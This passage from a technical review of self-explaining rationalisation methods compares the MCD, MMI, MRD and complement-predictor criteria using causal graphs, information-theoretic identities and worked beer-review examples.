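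The fork is T ← U → S, where the brand U influences both the taste remark T and the smell remark S. The two remarks agree in 82% of reviews. Knowing the brand blocks the fork, so among good-brand beers the smell remark is favourable 90% of the time whatever the taste remark is.

A collider, a variable at which two arrows meet head to head, behaves in the opposite way. Suppose the overall verdict V is favourable exactly when the smell and taste remarks both are, so the graph also contains T → V ← S. For a good-brand beer, the taste remark alone still doesn't help predict the smell remark. But if the verdict is known to be unfavourable, a favourable taste remark means the smell remark must be unfavourable, while an unfavourable taste remark leaves a 90% chance that the smell remark is favourable. A collider blocks a path unless the collider or one of its effects is known.

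A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent given that set. In the brand graph, either U or S d-separates the taste remark from the smell label. The selector can choose only S, because U is not in the text.

Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to label leakage through the mask. If the selector picks a dash because the smell remark is unfavourable, the remark influences both the mask and the label. This is a fork, and selecting the smell remark blocks it.

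### Two lemmas and a theorem

The first lemma states that a rationale that d-separates the remaining text from the label contains every direct cause of the label that is in the text. A direct cause has an arrow straight to the label, with nothing in between to block it. If the cause were in the remaining text, this path would be open and the rationale would not d-separate that text from the label.

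The second lemma is the converse and needs an assumption, namely that the label has no causal effect on anything in the text. It states that a rationale containing every direct cause d-separates the remaining text from the label. The proof traces the possible paths from an unselected remark to the label:

- If the last arrow points into the label, it comes from a direct cause. The rationale contains this cause, so the path is blocked.
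- If the last arrow points out of the label, the path includes an effect of the label. But the path starts in the text, which the label doesn't influence, so somewhere along it two arrows must meet at a collider. This collider is an effect of the label, so neither it nor any of its own effects can be in the rationale, and the path stays blocked.

Together, the lemmas prove the theorem that, if the label causes nothing in the text, the rationale d-separates the remaining text from the label if and only if it contains every direct cause of the label.

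The rationale may contain other text as well. The smell and taste remarks together meet the condition, and so does the whole review, because then no text remains outside the rationale. Liu and colleagues rely on the regulariser Ω to keep the rationale short.

The theorem is close to an older idea, the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest useless for predicting it. In a causal graph, the smallest blanket normally consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In 1996, Koller and Sahami proposed using Markov blankets to select features. If the label has no effects in the text, the blanket contains only the label's direct causes, which are the rationale that Liu and colleagues want.

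The Markov blanket includes an effect's other causes because of colliders. Suppose the smell score and the palate remark both influence the verdict. A favourable verdict despite a poor palate remark then suggests a high smell score. So once the verdict is known, the palate remark helps predict the smell label, although neither influences the other.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only the first lemma holds if the label influences the text. A rationale that meets the condition still contains every direct cause of the label, but it may also have to contain effects of the label. In Chang and colleagues' example, where the smell label influences the verdict, selecting only the smell remark leaves 0.21 bits of information about the label in the rest of the review, and selecting the verdict as well leaves none.

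### Who gives the score

Liu and colleagues mention two kinds of exception to their assumption that the label doesn't influence the input. In some artificial image datasets, people label an image and then edit it to fit the label. In some time series, earlier labels influence how researchers collect later data.

Beer reviews, the paper's main example, may be another exception because the reviewers gave the scores themselves. The graph that Chang and colleagues use therefore has an arrow from the smell score to the overall verdict.

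It seems even more realistic that the reviewer smells the beer, and that this experience causes both the score and the remark. The text then doesn't cause the score. This exposes a gap in the proof of the second lemma, which assumes that every direct cause of the label is in the text. Here the direct cause is the reviewer's experience, which can't be part of a rationale.

A small change to the brand example shows the consequence. Let Q be the smell as the reviewer experiences it, and suppose that it is good for 90% of good-brand beers and 10% of bad-brand ones. The smell remark and the smell label each match Q with probability 0.9, independently of each other. The taste remark depends on the brand as before. The path from the taste remark to the label is now

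T ← U → Q → Y,

and the smell remark doesn't block it. If the smell remark is favourable, the label is positive with probability 0.88 when the taste remark is also favourable, and with probability 0.63 when it isn't. MCD therefore rewards selecting the taste remark too, because it gives further evidence about the reviewer's experience.

| How the smell score arises | Direct causes in the text | Smallest rationale that meets the condition |
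|---|---|---|
| A reader scores the finished text | Smell remark | Smell remark |
| The smell remark leads to the score, and the score to the verdict | Smell remark | Smell remark and verdict |
| The experience of the smell leads to both the score and the smell remark | None | Smell and taste remarks |

The theorem covers only the first row. It applies to datasets labelled by outside annotators, but probably not to beer reviews or to hotel reviews scored by the guests who wrote them.

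### From measured independence back to the graph

The theorem is about paths in a graph, whereas a training procedure can only measure dependence in data. d-separation implies independence, but the converse can fail. To infer the graph from the data, researchers must assume that the variables have no independences beyond those that d-separation implies, an assumption called faithfulness in causal inference. It is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation, so "causal faithfulness" is a safer name here.

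Repetition can violate causal faithfulness. Suppose a reader scores finished reviews by the remark about smell, and each review's closing sentence always repeats that remark's verdict. If the rationale contains only the closing sentence, the smell remark adds no information about the label, so the measured dependence is zero. MCD would therefore accept either sentence, even though the smell remark is the direct cause of the label and its arrow to the label is unblocked.

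Real reviews rarely contain perfect copies, but a near copy lowers the dependence almost as much. If the closing sentence agrees with the smell remark in 99% of reviews, selecting the closing sentence leaves only about 0.02 bits of dependence. The selector can learn little from such a small signal when training is noisy and the regulariser also influences what it selects.

Two influences can also cancel out. If half of all reviewers jokingly praised smells they disliked, and the text gave no sign of the joke, the smell remark would influence the label without being correlated with it. Such an exact balance is unlikely in practice, so repetition is probably the greater problem.

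### The KL loss and its two training steps

To use the condition in training, Liu and colleagues need a measure of dependence. They mention several, including mutual information and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure that can also detect nonlinear relationships. They choose KL divergence for its simplicity. If the remaining text adds nothing, the rationale gives the same label probabilities as the full review, so P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X). The selector therefore minimises

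E[ D( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z) ) ] + Ω(M).

When the smell remark in a review from the original brand example is favourable, the probability of a positive label is 0.9 given either the full text or the smell remark alone, so the divergence is zero. Given only the taste remark, the probability is 0.756 if that remark is favourable, a divergence of 0.10 bits, and 0.244 if it is unfavourable, a divergence of 1.40 bits. Since the two remarks agree in 82% of reviews, the average divergence for the taste remark is 0.33 bits.

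Neither distribution is known, so the predictor estimates both. The same network processes the full review and the rationale, producing the forecasts Q(Y | X) and Q(Y | Z). Training repeats two steps for each batch of reviews:

1. The selector picks a rationale. The predictor receives the full review and a copy of the rationale that is disconnected from the selector. It learns to predict the label from each, using the sum of two cross-entropy losses. Because of the disconnection, the gradient of these losses can't reach the selector, which learns only from Ω in this step.
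2. The predictor's parameters are frozen and the selector picks a rationale again. The loss is now the divergence between the two forecasts, plus Ω. Its gradient passes through the frozen predictor to the mask and changes only the selector.

The full-text forecast doesn't depend on the mask, so it is a fixed target in the second step. The selector learns to reproduce this forecast and never receives the label loss directly. Liu and colleagues use accuracy on held-out reviews to decide when to stop training, so labels still influence which version of the selector they keep.

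### The same ranking as maximum mutual information

MCD looks very different from MMI, but with exact probabilities the two criteria rank rationales identically. This follows from the chain rule of information, which *Predictability maximization and the origins of word order harmony* (2024) uses in a study of word order. The rule states that the information two variables provide together is what the first provides alone plus what the second adds. The rationale and the remaining text together make up the review, so

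I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X_-Z | Z).

The left side depends only on the data. Any selector that raises the first term on the right, which is what MMI rewards, must lower the second term by the same amount. The second term is also the average KL divergence that MCD minimises:

E[ D( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z) ) ] = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X_-Z | Z).

MMI minimises H(Y | Z), and MCD minimises H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X). The selector cannot change H(Y | X), and both methods add the same regulariser, so their ideal losses differ only by a constant and the best rationale is the same at every sparsity level.

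| Example | Rationale | I(Y; Z), which MMI maximises | I(Y; X_-Z \| Z), which MCD minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | Smell remark | 0.53 | 0 |
| Brand | Taste remark | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Brand | Noise | 0 | 0.53 |
| Tie | Smell remark | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tie | Verdict | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tie | Palate remark | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tie | Smell remark and verdict | 0.74 | 0 |

MCD therefore cannot break Chang and colleagues' tie. In the brand example, it ranks the taste remark above noise, as MMI does. Liu and colleagues concede part of this in their 2024 paper, writing that spurious features can still compete with causal ones under MCD and that MCD doesn't treat them as noise.

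The equivalence also means that the theorem gives no reason to prefer MCD over MMI. A rationale leaves no dependence exactly when it is as informative as the full review, which is when MMI reaches its maximum. So if the graph assumptions hold, a rationale that reaches this maximum also contains every direct cause.

### Earlier forms of the equivalence

The 2023 paper presents MCD as a distinct criterion and doesn't discuss this identity, but earlier work contains most of its parts. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) analyses explanation methods that remove part of the input. If a method handles the missing features correctly, its average loss on the true labels measures mutual information, up to a constant. Its loss relative to the model's output on the full input measures a KL divergence.

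Chen and colleagues had already derived a loss like MCD's from mutual information in L2X, in 2018. It trains the predictor, given only the selected features, to match the output of the model being explained. The loss is the cross-entropy between that model's output on the full input and the prediction from the selection, which equals their KL divergence plus a constant. The main difference is that L2X's full-input output comes from a model that is already trained, while MCD's comes from a predictor that is still being trained.

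*INVASE* (Yoon et al., 2019) uses a selector, a predictor and a third network called the baseline. According to Jethani and colleagues, the method is meant to find a minimal set of features that gives the same label distribution as the full input, which is MCD's condition. INVASE subtracts the baseline's score on the full input from the predictor's score on the selected features. Jethani and colleagues note that this makes the gradients less noisy but doesn't change the objective for the selector or the predictor. The term that separates MCD's ideal loss from MMI's is also a constant, since neither it nor the baseline's score depends on which features are selected.

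Brown et al. (2012) showed in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* that Markov blanket algorithms for ordinary feature selection, where every example has the same fixed features, approximately maximise the likelihood of the labels given the selected features. Maximising this likelihood is the same as minimising cross-entropy. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) proves a related result for a rationalisation method. When the method's cross-entropy losses reach their optimum, the rationale and the full text give the same predictions.

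MCD doesn't have to use KL divergence. Liu and colleagues also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative that is zero for the same rationales but can rank the others differently from KL divergence, and therefore from MMI. The change made no consistent difference in their nine comparisons on beer reviews, where the Jensen–Shannon version had the higher rationale F1 in five and the KL version in four.

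### Short rationales and hidden codes

The equivalence matters most when a rationale is too short to contain the whole cause. In the test reviews, annotators marked an average of 18.5% of the text as relevant to appearance, 15.6% to smell and 12.4% to palate. Some of the experiments use a sparsity level of 10%, so a rationale can contain at most about 54% of the marked text on appearance, 64% on smell and 81% on palate.

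If all the marked words were direct causes, no rationale of this length could meet the condition, and the theorem does not establish which incomplete rationale is best. MCD then picks the one that leaves the least dependence, which is again the most informative. In the earlier example with three smell remarks and room for only one remark, MCD selects the taste remark, as MMI does. The problem may be milder in real reviews, because a few words from a passage often carry most of its information.

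A rationale can also satisfy MCD by acting as a code, for example if the selector picks a comma when the remark about smell is favourable and a dash when it is unfavourable. The comma is then enough to tell that the remark is favourable, so the remaining text adds nothing and the KL divergence is zero.

Liu and colleagues' argument about leakage shows that the dash becomes uninformative once the rationale contains the smell remark, but not that the smell remark stays informative once the rationale contains the dash. The arrow from the smell remark to the label is still open, so the dash does not d-separate the remaining text from the label. The remaining text and the label are independent given the dash only because the choice of punctuation exactly matches the smell remark. This violates causal faithfulness in the same way as the repeated sentence.

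The theorem does not cover such codes because it assumes the rationale is a fixed set of variables, while a selector can choose different positions in every review. Jethani and colleagues show that this choice can convey degrees of uncertainty as well as a yes or no. The predictor can use each mask to look up a forecast in a list, so the position of a single token is enough to closely match most forecasts made from the full text.

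### Where better rationales could come from

If the ideal criteria are equivalent, MCD's better rationales must come from how training approximates them. The new loss alone explains less of the improvement than one might expect, because the average of D( P(Y | X) ‖ Q(Y | Z) ) equals RNP's label loss minus H(Y | X) whenever the full-text forecast is correct, even if the predictor's forecast from the rationale is poor.

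Interlocking is an example of this. When the predictor has adapted to taste remarks, RNP's loss is 0.80 bits for the taste remark and 1 bit for the smell remark, while MCD's is 0.33 and 0.53 bits. Both losses are 0.20 bits lower for the taste remark, so both keep the selector choosing it.

MCD also trains the predictor on full reviews, which is probably the more important difference. RNP's predictor learns only from selected text, and Liu and colleagues identified this in 2025 as a reason why it evaluates other candidates badly. MCD's predictor is trained on smell remarks even if the selector never picks one. In the brand example, it can learn that the taste remark is irrelevant whenever the smell remark is present. If this carries over to inputs with only the smell remark, its forecast for them is 0.9, and the loss falls from 0.33 bits to zero when the selector switches from taste to smell.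 In FR and A2R, a network that guides the selection also learns from text outside the rationale.

MCD may also help because its target, the full-text forecast, is smoother than the label. For example, a review might praise the smell and criticise the taste but, unusually, have a negative smell label. If the predictor handles both remarks correctly, RNP's loss is 3.32 bits for the smell remark and only 0.40 for the taste remark, so this review pushes the selector towards taste. MCD compares each rationale with the full-text forecast, a 0.9 probability of a positive label, so its loss is zero for smell and 1.40 bits for taste. Such reviews average out in a large dataset, but a selector trained on individual labels receives noisier feedback and can overfit to the exceptions. MCD loses this advantage if the predictor memorises the labels of full reviews.

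The full-text forecast can also mislead the selector. If the predictor bases its forecast for a full review on the taste remark, selecting only that remark produces the same forecast, so the divergence is zero. MCD then trains the selector to reproduce the predictor's mistake. The cross-entropy losses should eventually correct the predictor, but the selector has no independent signal of the error.

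Several results fit an explanation based on training. MCD's rationales got only slightly worse when Liu and colleagues planted a code in the selector, although the ideal criterion permits codes. In the 2023 paper, MCD also converged much faster than FR on appearance and smell, with the same learning rate and batch size and similar final F1 scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to avoiding local optima, which is an advantage in how the model trains and not necessarily in the criterion.

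The largest gap appeared with BERT, a pretrained language model, on the less correlated appearance reviews, where MCD reached an F1 of 87.1 and RNP only 14.7. RNP had reached 72.3 with a much smaller network. Spurious correlations can hardly explain RNP's drop, since only the network had changed. Liu and colleagues call the difficulties with pretrained models mysterious and say the results are very sensitive to training settings.

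Weak baselines account for another part of the reported advantage. On appearance at 10% sparsity, the 2023 paper compares MCD's F1 of 63.9 with 23.6 for RNP, a figure it takes from Yue and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper reports 60.0 for RNP in the same setting, which reduces MCD's lead from 40.3 points to 3.9.

A direct test would be to train RNP's predictor on full reviews as well as rationales but keep the label loss for the selector. If this hybrid matched MCD, the full-text training would explain the gain. If MCD still did better, the smoother target would be the more likely cause. The 2023 paper compares MCD only with complete methods, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

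## Judging a rationale by the text that remains without it

MCD measures how much the remaining text adds to predicting the label once the rationale is known. A related group of methods hides the rationale and measures how well the remaining text predicts the label. If it still predicts the label well, the selector has left evidence out of the rationale.

### Leaving nothing useful behind

Yu and colleagues made this a training goal in 2019, mainly to prevent codes in the mask. They require the rationale to be sufficient, P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X), which is also MCD's condition. They also require it to be comprehensive:

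H(Y | X_-Z) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h.

The remaining text must leave at least h bits more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, where h is a margin that the researchers choose. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which nobody could infer the label from the unselected words at all. (Comprehensiveness is also the name of a test for finished explanations, which *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) computes as the relative drop in confidence when the rationale is removed.)

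The complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the remaining text, enforces this condition. If L_p is the main predictor's loss and L_c the complement predictor's, the selector minimises

L_p + λ · max( L_p − L_c + h, 0 )

plus penalties for length and scattered words. The second term reaches zero once the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by the margin h.

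This discourages codes. If the selector picks a dash whenever the smell remark is unfavourable, the remark stays in the remaining text. Both predictors then have a loss of 0.47 bits, so the selector incurs the full penalty of λh.

According to a theorem in the same paper, a selection that meets all the conditions is a global optimum of the loss. The theorem doesn't establish that the selected text causes the label, and comprehensiveness can even add spurious text to the rationale. In the brand example, selecting only the smell remark leaves the taste remark in the remaining text. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits with the rationale and 0.80 with the remaining text, a difference of 0.33. If h is larger than 0.33, the rationale can satisfy the condition only if it also includes the taste remark, which raises the difference to 0.53.

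Yu and colleagues saw something similar in a task about relations between two marked nouns. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the marked nouns were "software" and "company", but their system also selected "working" and "loans". They suspected that such words correlate with the labels in the dataset.

On beer appearance, the complement predictor mostly helped the selector find more of the relevant text. With 20% of the words selected, recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2%. With 10% selected, precision barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.5%. The selector that first predicts the label, which is prone to encoding that label in its choice of words, gained much more, with recall rising from 59.6% to 79.4%.

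The rationales were still far from comprehensive. On reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, with about eight words selected, the complement predictor reached 73.2% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. A predictor trained on the words that the original system left behind reached 74.6%. Two human evaluators who saw only the words left unselected by the full new system said they could not tell the sentiment in 54.0% of cases, up from 43.5% for the original system. When they had to guess, they were right 58.0% of the time, down from 63.5%.

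### Gaps that give the label away

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had already trained a selector against a predictor of this kind, but their reason was redundancy in the text. They wanted to show moderators which words in a Wikipedia comment are personal attacks. If a comment contains two insults, either one is enough to classify it as an attack, so a short rationale may omit the other. A commenter who sees only the first insult highlighted could conclude that the second was acceptable.

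Hiding the rationale can itself reveal the label. A good selector marks insults in abusive comments and little or nothing in polite ones, so the second predictor can tell the two apart from the gaps alone. Training then penalizes the selector for marking the right words. Carton and colleagues therefore swapped masks during training. They sorted each batch of comments by how abusive they were and gave about half of them the mask of a comment from the opposite end of the list.

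With this correction, the second predictor raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58, while precision stayed at 0.48. The F1 of 0.53 was close to the average annotator's 0.55.

Carton and colleagues also found that the selector picked more than it needed even without the second predictor, which fits the theory poorly. Removing one selected phrase at a time improved the training objective in 65% of cases, but the other removals worsened it so much that the average effect was harmful. They suggest that the selector includes extra phrases when it is uncertain which one the prediction depends on. A criterion that rewards selecting only one of two insults may therefore still lead the selector to pick both in practice.

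### The forecast with and without a remark

In 2024, Liu and colleagues dropped the reward for predicting the label from the rationale altogether. Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), selects the text whose removal changes the label probabilities most:

maximise E[ D( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X_-Z) ) ] − Ω(M).

The argument uses the same causal graph as MCD. In the brand example, the taste remark adds nothing as long as the smell remark stays in the text, so removing the taste remark leaves the label probabilities unchanged, as does removing noise. If the smell remark is removed, a reader has to rely on the taste remark, and the probability of the more likely label falls from 0.9 to 0.756. The average divergence is then 0.33 bits.

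| Selected text | I(Y; Z), the MMI score | H(Y \| X_-Z) − H(Y \| Z), the complement predictor's handicap | MRD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell remark | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Taste remark | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Smell and taste remarks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Under MMI, a selector that starts on noise gains 0.20 bits by moving to the taste remark, and MCD also ranks the taste remark above noise. Under MRD, that move gains nothing, so the selector gains only by moving to the smell remark. MRD does this without a penalty for spurious features, so there is no penalty weight to balance.

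The drawback is that the reward for the smell remark also falls by 0.20 bits, from 0.53 to 0.33. The better the taste remark can replace the smell remark, the less the forecast changes when the smell remark is removed. If brand quality determined both remarks with 99% reliability instead of 90%, the MRD score of the smell remark would be only 0.05 bits. The signal therefore weakens as the spurious correlations in a dataset get stronger.

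The last row of the table shows a more serious limit. Once the selector has picked the smell remark, adding the taste remark raises the MRD score by 0.20 bits, while adding noise leaves it unchanged. MMI does the reverse, rewarding the taste remark only before the selector has found the cause.

Liu and colleagues write that the objective treats spurious features and noise alike as long as the cause is not selected. They don't discuss what happens once it is selected. This matters when the regulariser requires more text than the relevant passage contains. On palate, at a sparsity level of 30%, more than half of the rationale has to come from outside that passage. MRD then favours remarks on other aspects over noise. Rationale F1 cannot detect this because it counts both as equally wrong.

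### What MRD minimises

The MRD score has a simple form. The full review includes the remaining text, so with exact probabilities

E[ D( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X_-Z) ) ] = H(Y | X_-Z) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X_-Z).

The selector cannot change I(Y; X). Maximising the discrepancy is therefore the same as minimising I(Y; X_-Z), the information that the remaining text has about the label. (The paper writes the divergence in both directions. The derivation needs the full-text distribution first, as in the training objective.)

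By the chain rule, the score also equals I(Y; Z | X_-Z), the information the rationale adds about the label when the rest of the review is already known. MRD therefore selects text that the rest of the review cannot replace. MCD instead minimises I(Y; X_-Z | Z), the information the rest of the review adds when the rationale is already known, so it selects a rationale that can stand alone.

MRD also resembles the complement predictor, whose loss estimates H(Y | X_-Z). Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work used the remaining text for comprehensiveness, not causality, and had to balance several objectives. The first point concerns motivation more than mathematics, since both methods reward the selector for leaving uninformative text behind.

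The second point is more important. Yu and colleagues keep the main predictor's loss, so a selector that picks noise can still lower its loss by switching to the taste remark. The complement term increases this gain from 0.20 to 0.20 × (1 + λ) bits because it also includes the predictor's loss. MRD removes the gain by leaving out the rationale's own predictive power. It also has no margin, so it keeps rewarding the selector for removing anything that still predicts the label from the remaining text.

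### Room for one remark, room for three

When the rationale is too short for the whole cause, MRD can succeed where MMI fails. In the earlier example, the smell label follows the majority of three smell remarks. Each of them matches the brand's quality in 90% of reviews, and a single taste remark matches it in 99%. The scores, in bits, are:

| Room for | Best choice under MMI | Best choice under MRD |
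|---|---|---|
| One remark | Taste (0.77, against 0.56 for a smell remark) | Smell (0.09, against 0 for taste) |
| Two remarks | One smell remark and taste (0.83, against 0.82 for two smell remarks) | One smell remark and taste (0.18, against 0.17) |
| Three remarks | All three smell remarks (1.00, against 0.91 for two and taste) | Two smell remarks and taste (0.44, against 0.23 for all three) |

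When the rationale can contain only one remark, MRD does not select the taste remark, because the three smell remarks would still determine the label without it. If it can contain three, MRD selects the taste remark in place of one smell remark, even though the smell remark is a cause of the label. Selecting all three smell remarks would leave the taste remark in the text, and it predicts the label better than a single smell remark does.

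The proof that spurious text scores zero covers rationales that contain only spurious text or noise. It doesn't cover mixtures of causes and spurious text, which a selector produces when it picks about 20% of a review word by word.

Chang and colleagues' example, in which the smell remark, the overall verdict and the palate remark tie, shows a similar pattern. MRD gives the palate remark zero because the other two contain all its information about the label. But the smell remark and the verdict both score 0.13 bits, so MRD cannot separate the cause from the effect. If the rationale has room for two remarks, all three pairs score 0.21 bits, and MRD no longer rules out even the palate remark.

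### Two sentences with the same message

*Breaking Free from MMI* illustrates redundancy with the comment "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", in which both clauses express a positive sentiment. Suppose that each clause always reveals the label, and that half of all comments are labeled positive.

| Selected text | MMI score | MRD score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 | 0 |
| One half | 1 | 0 |
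| Both halves | 1 | 1 |

When either half of the evidence is enough to predict the label, removing only one half does not change the prediction. MRD therefore scores one half no higher than noise unless the selector also picks the other. If the rationale has room for only one half, MRD does not favor either over noise. The proof for MRD avoids this case by treating the cause as a single block that the selector picks whole or not at all.

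Sampling reduces the problem. If the selector picks each half independently with a probability of 10%, it picks both in 1% of draws, for an average MRD score of 0.01 bits. Raising the probability for one half by a percentage point adds 0.001 bits under MRD, compared with 0.009 under MMI. The MRD signal is weak at first but grows as the selector picks the other half more often.

Near copies cause almost the same problem. Suppose the only informative parts of the text are the smell remark and the earlier closing sentence that agrees with it in 99% of reviews. Removing the smell remark changes the forecast by only 0.02 bits on average, and removing the closing sentence doesn't change it at all. Removing both changes it by 0.53 bits. An MRD selector that finds this larger change selects both, though only the smell remark is a cause.

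Redundancy is common in real text. Carton and colleagues found that 29% of the annotated comments with a personal attack contained more than one. Yu and colleagues also tested their system on finding related questions in a forum about the operating system Ubuntu. The selected 20% of the words gave a mean average precision (a measure of how high the related questions rank) of 48.6, and the other 80% gave 46.1. The researchers attribute the small difference partly to the many informative words in each question.

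MRD still found good rationales in beer reviews at a sparsity level of 10%, so the weak signal does not usually prevent this. Rationales this short must leave out some relevant text. Perhaps that text was not informative enough to replace the selected words, or the sampled masks removed enough of it at once.

### Training against the remaining text

MRD alternates between the same two training steps as MCD but uses the remaining text instead of the rationale. The predictor learns to predict the label from the full review and from a copy in which zeros replace the selected words. The selector then learns to increase the difference between the two predictions while keeping its selection short.

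One network produces both forecasts. Liu and colleagues report that two separate networks sometimes work even better.

Replacing the rationale with the remaining text turns cooperation into a contest. MCD's selector tries to make the predictor's two forecasts agree. MRD's selector tries to leave a text from which the predictor fails, while the predictor trains to succeed on that same text. If Q is the predictor's forecast from the remaining text and the full-text forecast is exact, the average divergence is

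I(Y; Z | X_-Z) + E[ D( P(Y | X_-Z) ‖ Q(Y | X_-Z) ) ].

The second term is the predictor's error. In RNP and MCD, the selector learns to avoid candidate text on which the predictor makes errors. Here an error adds to the score, so the selector can raise it by removing text in ways that mislead the predictor.

Suppose a predictor is 95% sure that a review containing "the movie was not great" is negative when it reads the full text. If the selector removes "not great" and the predictor becomes undecided, the divergence is 0.71 bits. If the selector removes only "not" and the predictor becomes 95% sure that the review is positive, the divergence is 3.8 bits. "Not" alone therefore scores far higher than "not great", although "great" is part of the reason for the label.

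The predictor can learn from such cases that a gap before "great" signals a negative review, and the advantage then disappears. Whether the predictor learns this fast enough has to be tested by experiment. Training seems to have stayed stable with the small recurrent networks used in most of the paper's experiments, but with BERT on appearance the standard deviation of rationale F1 across runs was 8.8 points.

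The problem with gaps that Carton and colleagues describe could also affect MRD, which has no mask swapping. It is probably mild for beer reviews, because the selector removes about the same share of every review, whether positive or negative. In a task like Carton and colleagues', where only one class contains anything to select, the gaps could reveal the label even after a perfect selection, and MRD would then not reward that selection.

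### Which text the final prediction uses

RNP's guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction depends on the predictor receiving only the rationale. Liu and colleagues introduce MRD within this framework and praise self-explaining methods because "the prediction is made based on the explanation itself". But MRD's objective never trains the predictor on the rationale. In the step-by-step PyTorch implementation in the paper's appendix, the predictor receives only the full review and the remaining text.

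The paper does not specify which input produces the final prediction. Its result tables report sparsity, precision, recall and F1, but not accuracy. It gives the prediction "positive" for one example review, but not the input that produced it. There are three possibilities, with different consequences for the guarantee.

If the predictor uses the full review, it receives the kind of text it was trained on, but any unselected word can affect the prediction, so the guarantee is lost. The rationale then shows which words would change the prediction if they were removed. That may be a useful explanation, but it is the same kind as those computed afterwards for an ordinary classifier, which the paper describes as possibly unfaithful.

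If the same predictor receives only the rationale, the guarantee holds in RNP's limited sense, with the mask fixed. However, the prediction may be poor because, at a sparsity level of 10%, the predictor has trained on reviews with all or about 90% of their words and would now receive only the 10% in the rationale. MCD and *Breaking Free from MMI* avoid this mismatch by training their predictors on rationales.

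The third possibility is to train a new predictor on the finished rationales. Liu and colleagues hint at this when they describe rationales as cleaned data for training other models. The guarantee would then apply to the new predictor, again with the mask fixed. Label leakage through the mask might also be less of a risk than in RNP, because the selector was never trained with a predictor whose feedback could lead it to encode the label in the rationale.

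Even a new predictor could fail, because MRD doesn't require the rationale to be sufficient. Suppose that every film review contains one of four equally common phrases, "truly great", "not great", "truly terrible" or "not terrible", and that the label matches the phrase's meaning. Removing either word of the phrase leaves the label completely uncertain. The word "not" alone therefore has the highest possible MRD score, 1 bit, and adding "great" does not raise it. But a predictor that receives only "not" can only guess the label.

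## Diminishing returns of mutual information, and selection by representation norm

When two clauses of a comment express the same opinion, MRD gives the selector no reward for picking just one of them, while MMI gives full reward for the first one picked and almost none for the second. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues describe this drop in MMI's reward as a problem of diminishing marginal returns. Their method, N2R (norm to rationale), instead trains the selector to pick text that produces a vector with a large norm inside the predictor.

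### When the second half adds less

Let R₁ and R₂ be two halves of a complete rationale. By the chain rule,

I(Y; R₁, R₂) = I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂ | R₁).

Returns diminish if

I(Y; R₂ | R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂),

so that the second half adds no more after the first than it provides alone. Liu and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the two halves together provide at most the sum of what each provides separately. By the chain rule, the assumption is the same inequality in another form, and they acknowledge in an appendix that it can fail. An identity gives a better idea of when it holds:

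I(Y; R₂) − I(Y; R₂ | R₁) = I(R₁; R₂) − I(R₁; R₂ | Y).

Returns diminish when the halves share more information across all reviews than among reviews with the same label. Sentences that are independent given the label always meet this condition. If several such sentences each agree with the label in 90% of reviews, the first provides 0.53 bits, and the next three add 0.21, 0.12 and 0.06.

The inequality fails for words that are informative only in combination. In the earlier example with phrases such as "not great" and "truly terrible", "great" provides no information on its own but 1 bit after "not". MMI therefore gives no reward for selecting only one of the two words and the full reward for selecting both. Ordinary reviews are less extreme, because "good" usually suggests a positive label even without the word before it.

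Small gains do not change what MMI ranks highest. A fourth sentence worth 0.06 bits still scores higher than noise of the same length, so an ideal selector would include it. But a noisy gradient can easily hide such a small reward. MMI scores the second half the same as noise only when it is completely redundant.

### A flat output function

The predictor's last step can weaken the reward further. With two classes, it converts a score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which flattens out at high and low scores. Suppose each clause of a positive comment adds 3 to the score. The first clause raises the probability of a positive label from 50% to 95.3%, and the second raises it to 99.8%. The loss falls from 1 bit to 0.07 and then to 0.004, so the selector gets little extra reward for including the second clause.

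An overconfident predictor can reach this flat region while the text still has new information to add. But the flatness mainly affects reviews the predictor already classifies correctly. If the label in the example were negative, the cross-entropy loss would keep rising almost in proportion to the score, and the gradient would stay large.

### Swapping marked words for random ones

Liu and colleagues looked for diminishing returns in a trained RNP predictor. They took the rationales that annotators had marked and replaced a varying share of the tokens with random unmarked tokens from the same review, keeping the number of tokens constant. On the smell task, accuracy was about 60% with no marked tokens and about 80% with only marked ones. Once more than 60% of the tokens were marked, accuracy and loss both improved more slowly.

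This suggests that the marked words are partly redundant. If a single word decided each label, accuracy would rise linearly with the chance that this word remained after the swap.

However, as Liu and colleagues argue in their 2025 study of cross-entropy, RNP's predictor can fit the marked words poorly. On hotel cleanliness, its accuracy with the complete marked rationales was only about 85%, far below its accuracy with the selector's choices. The replacement experiment cannot distinguish the effect of this poor fit from that of diminishing information.

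### Rewarding a long vector

The predictor's encoder turns the rationale into a single vector, Enc(Z), from which a final layer makes the prediction. The norm ‖Enc(Z)‖₂ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the replacement experiment, the norm kept rising as the share of genuine tokens grew, and it rose faster towards the end. N2R therefore uses it to train the selector, alternating between two steps as MCD does:

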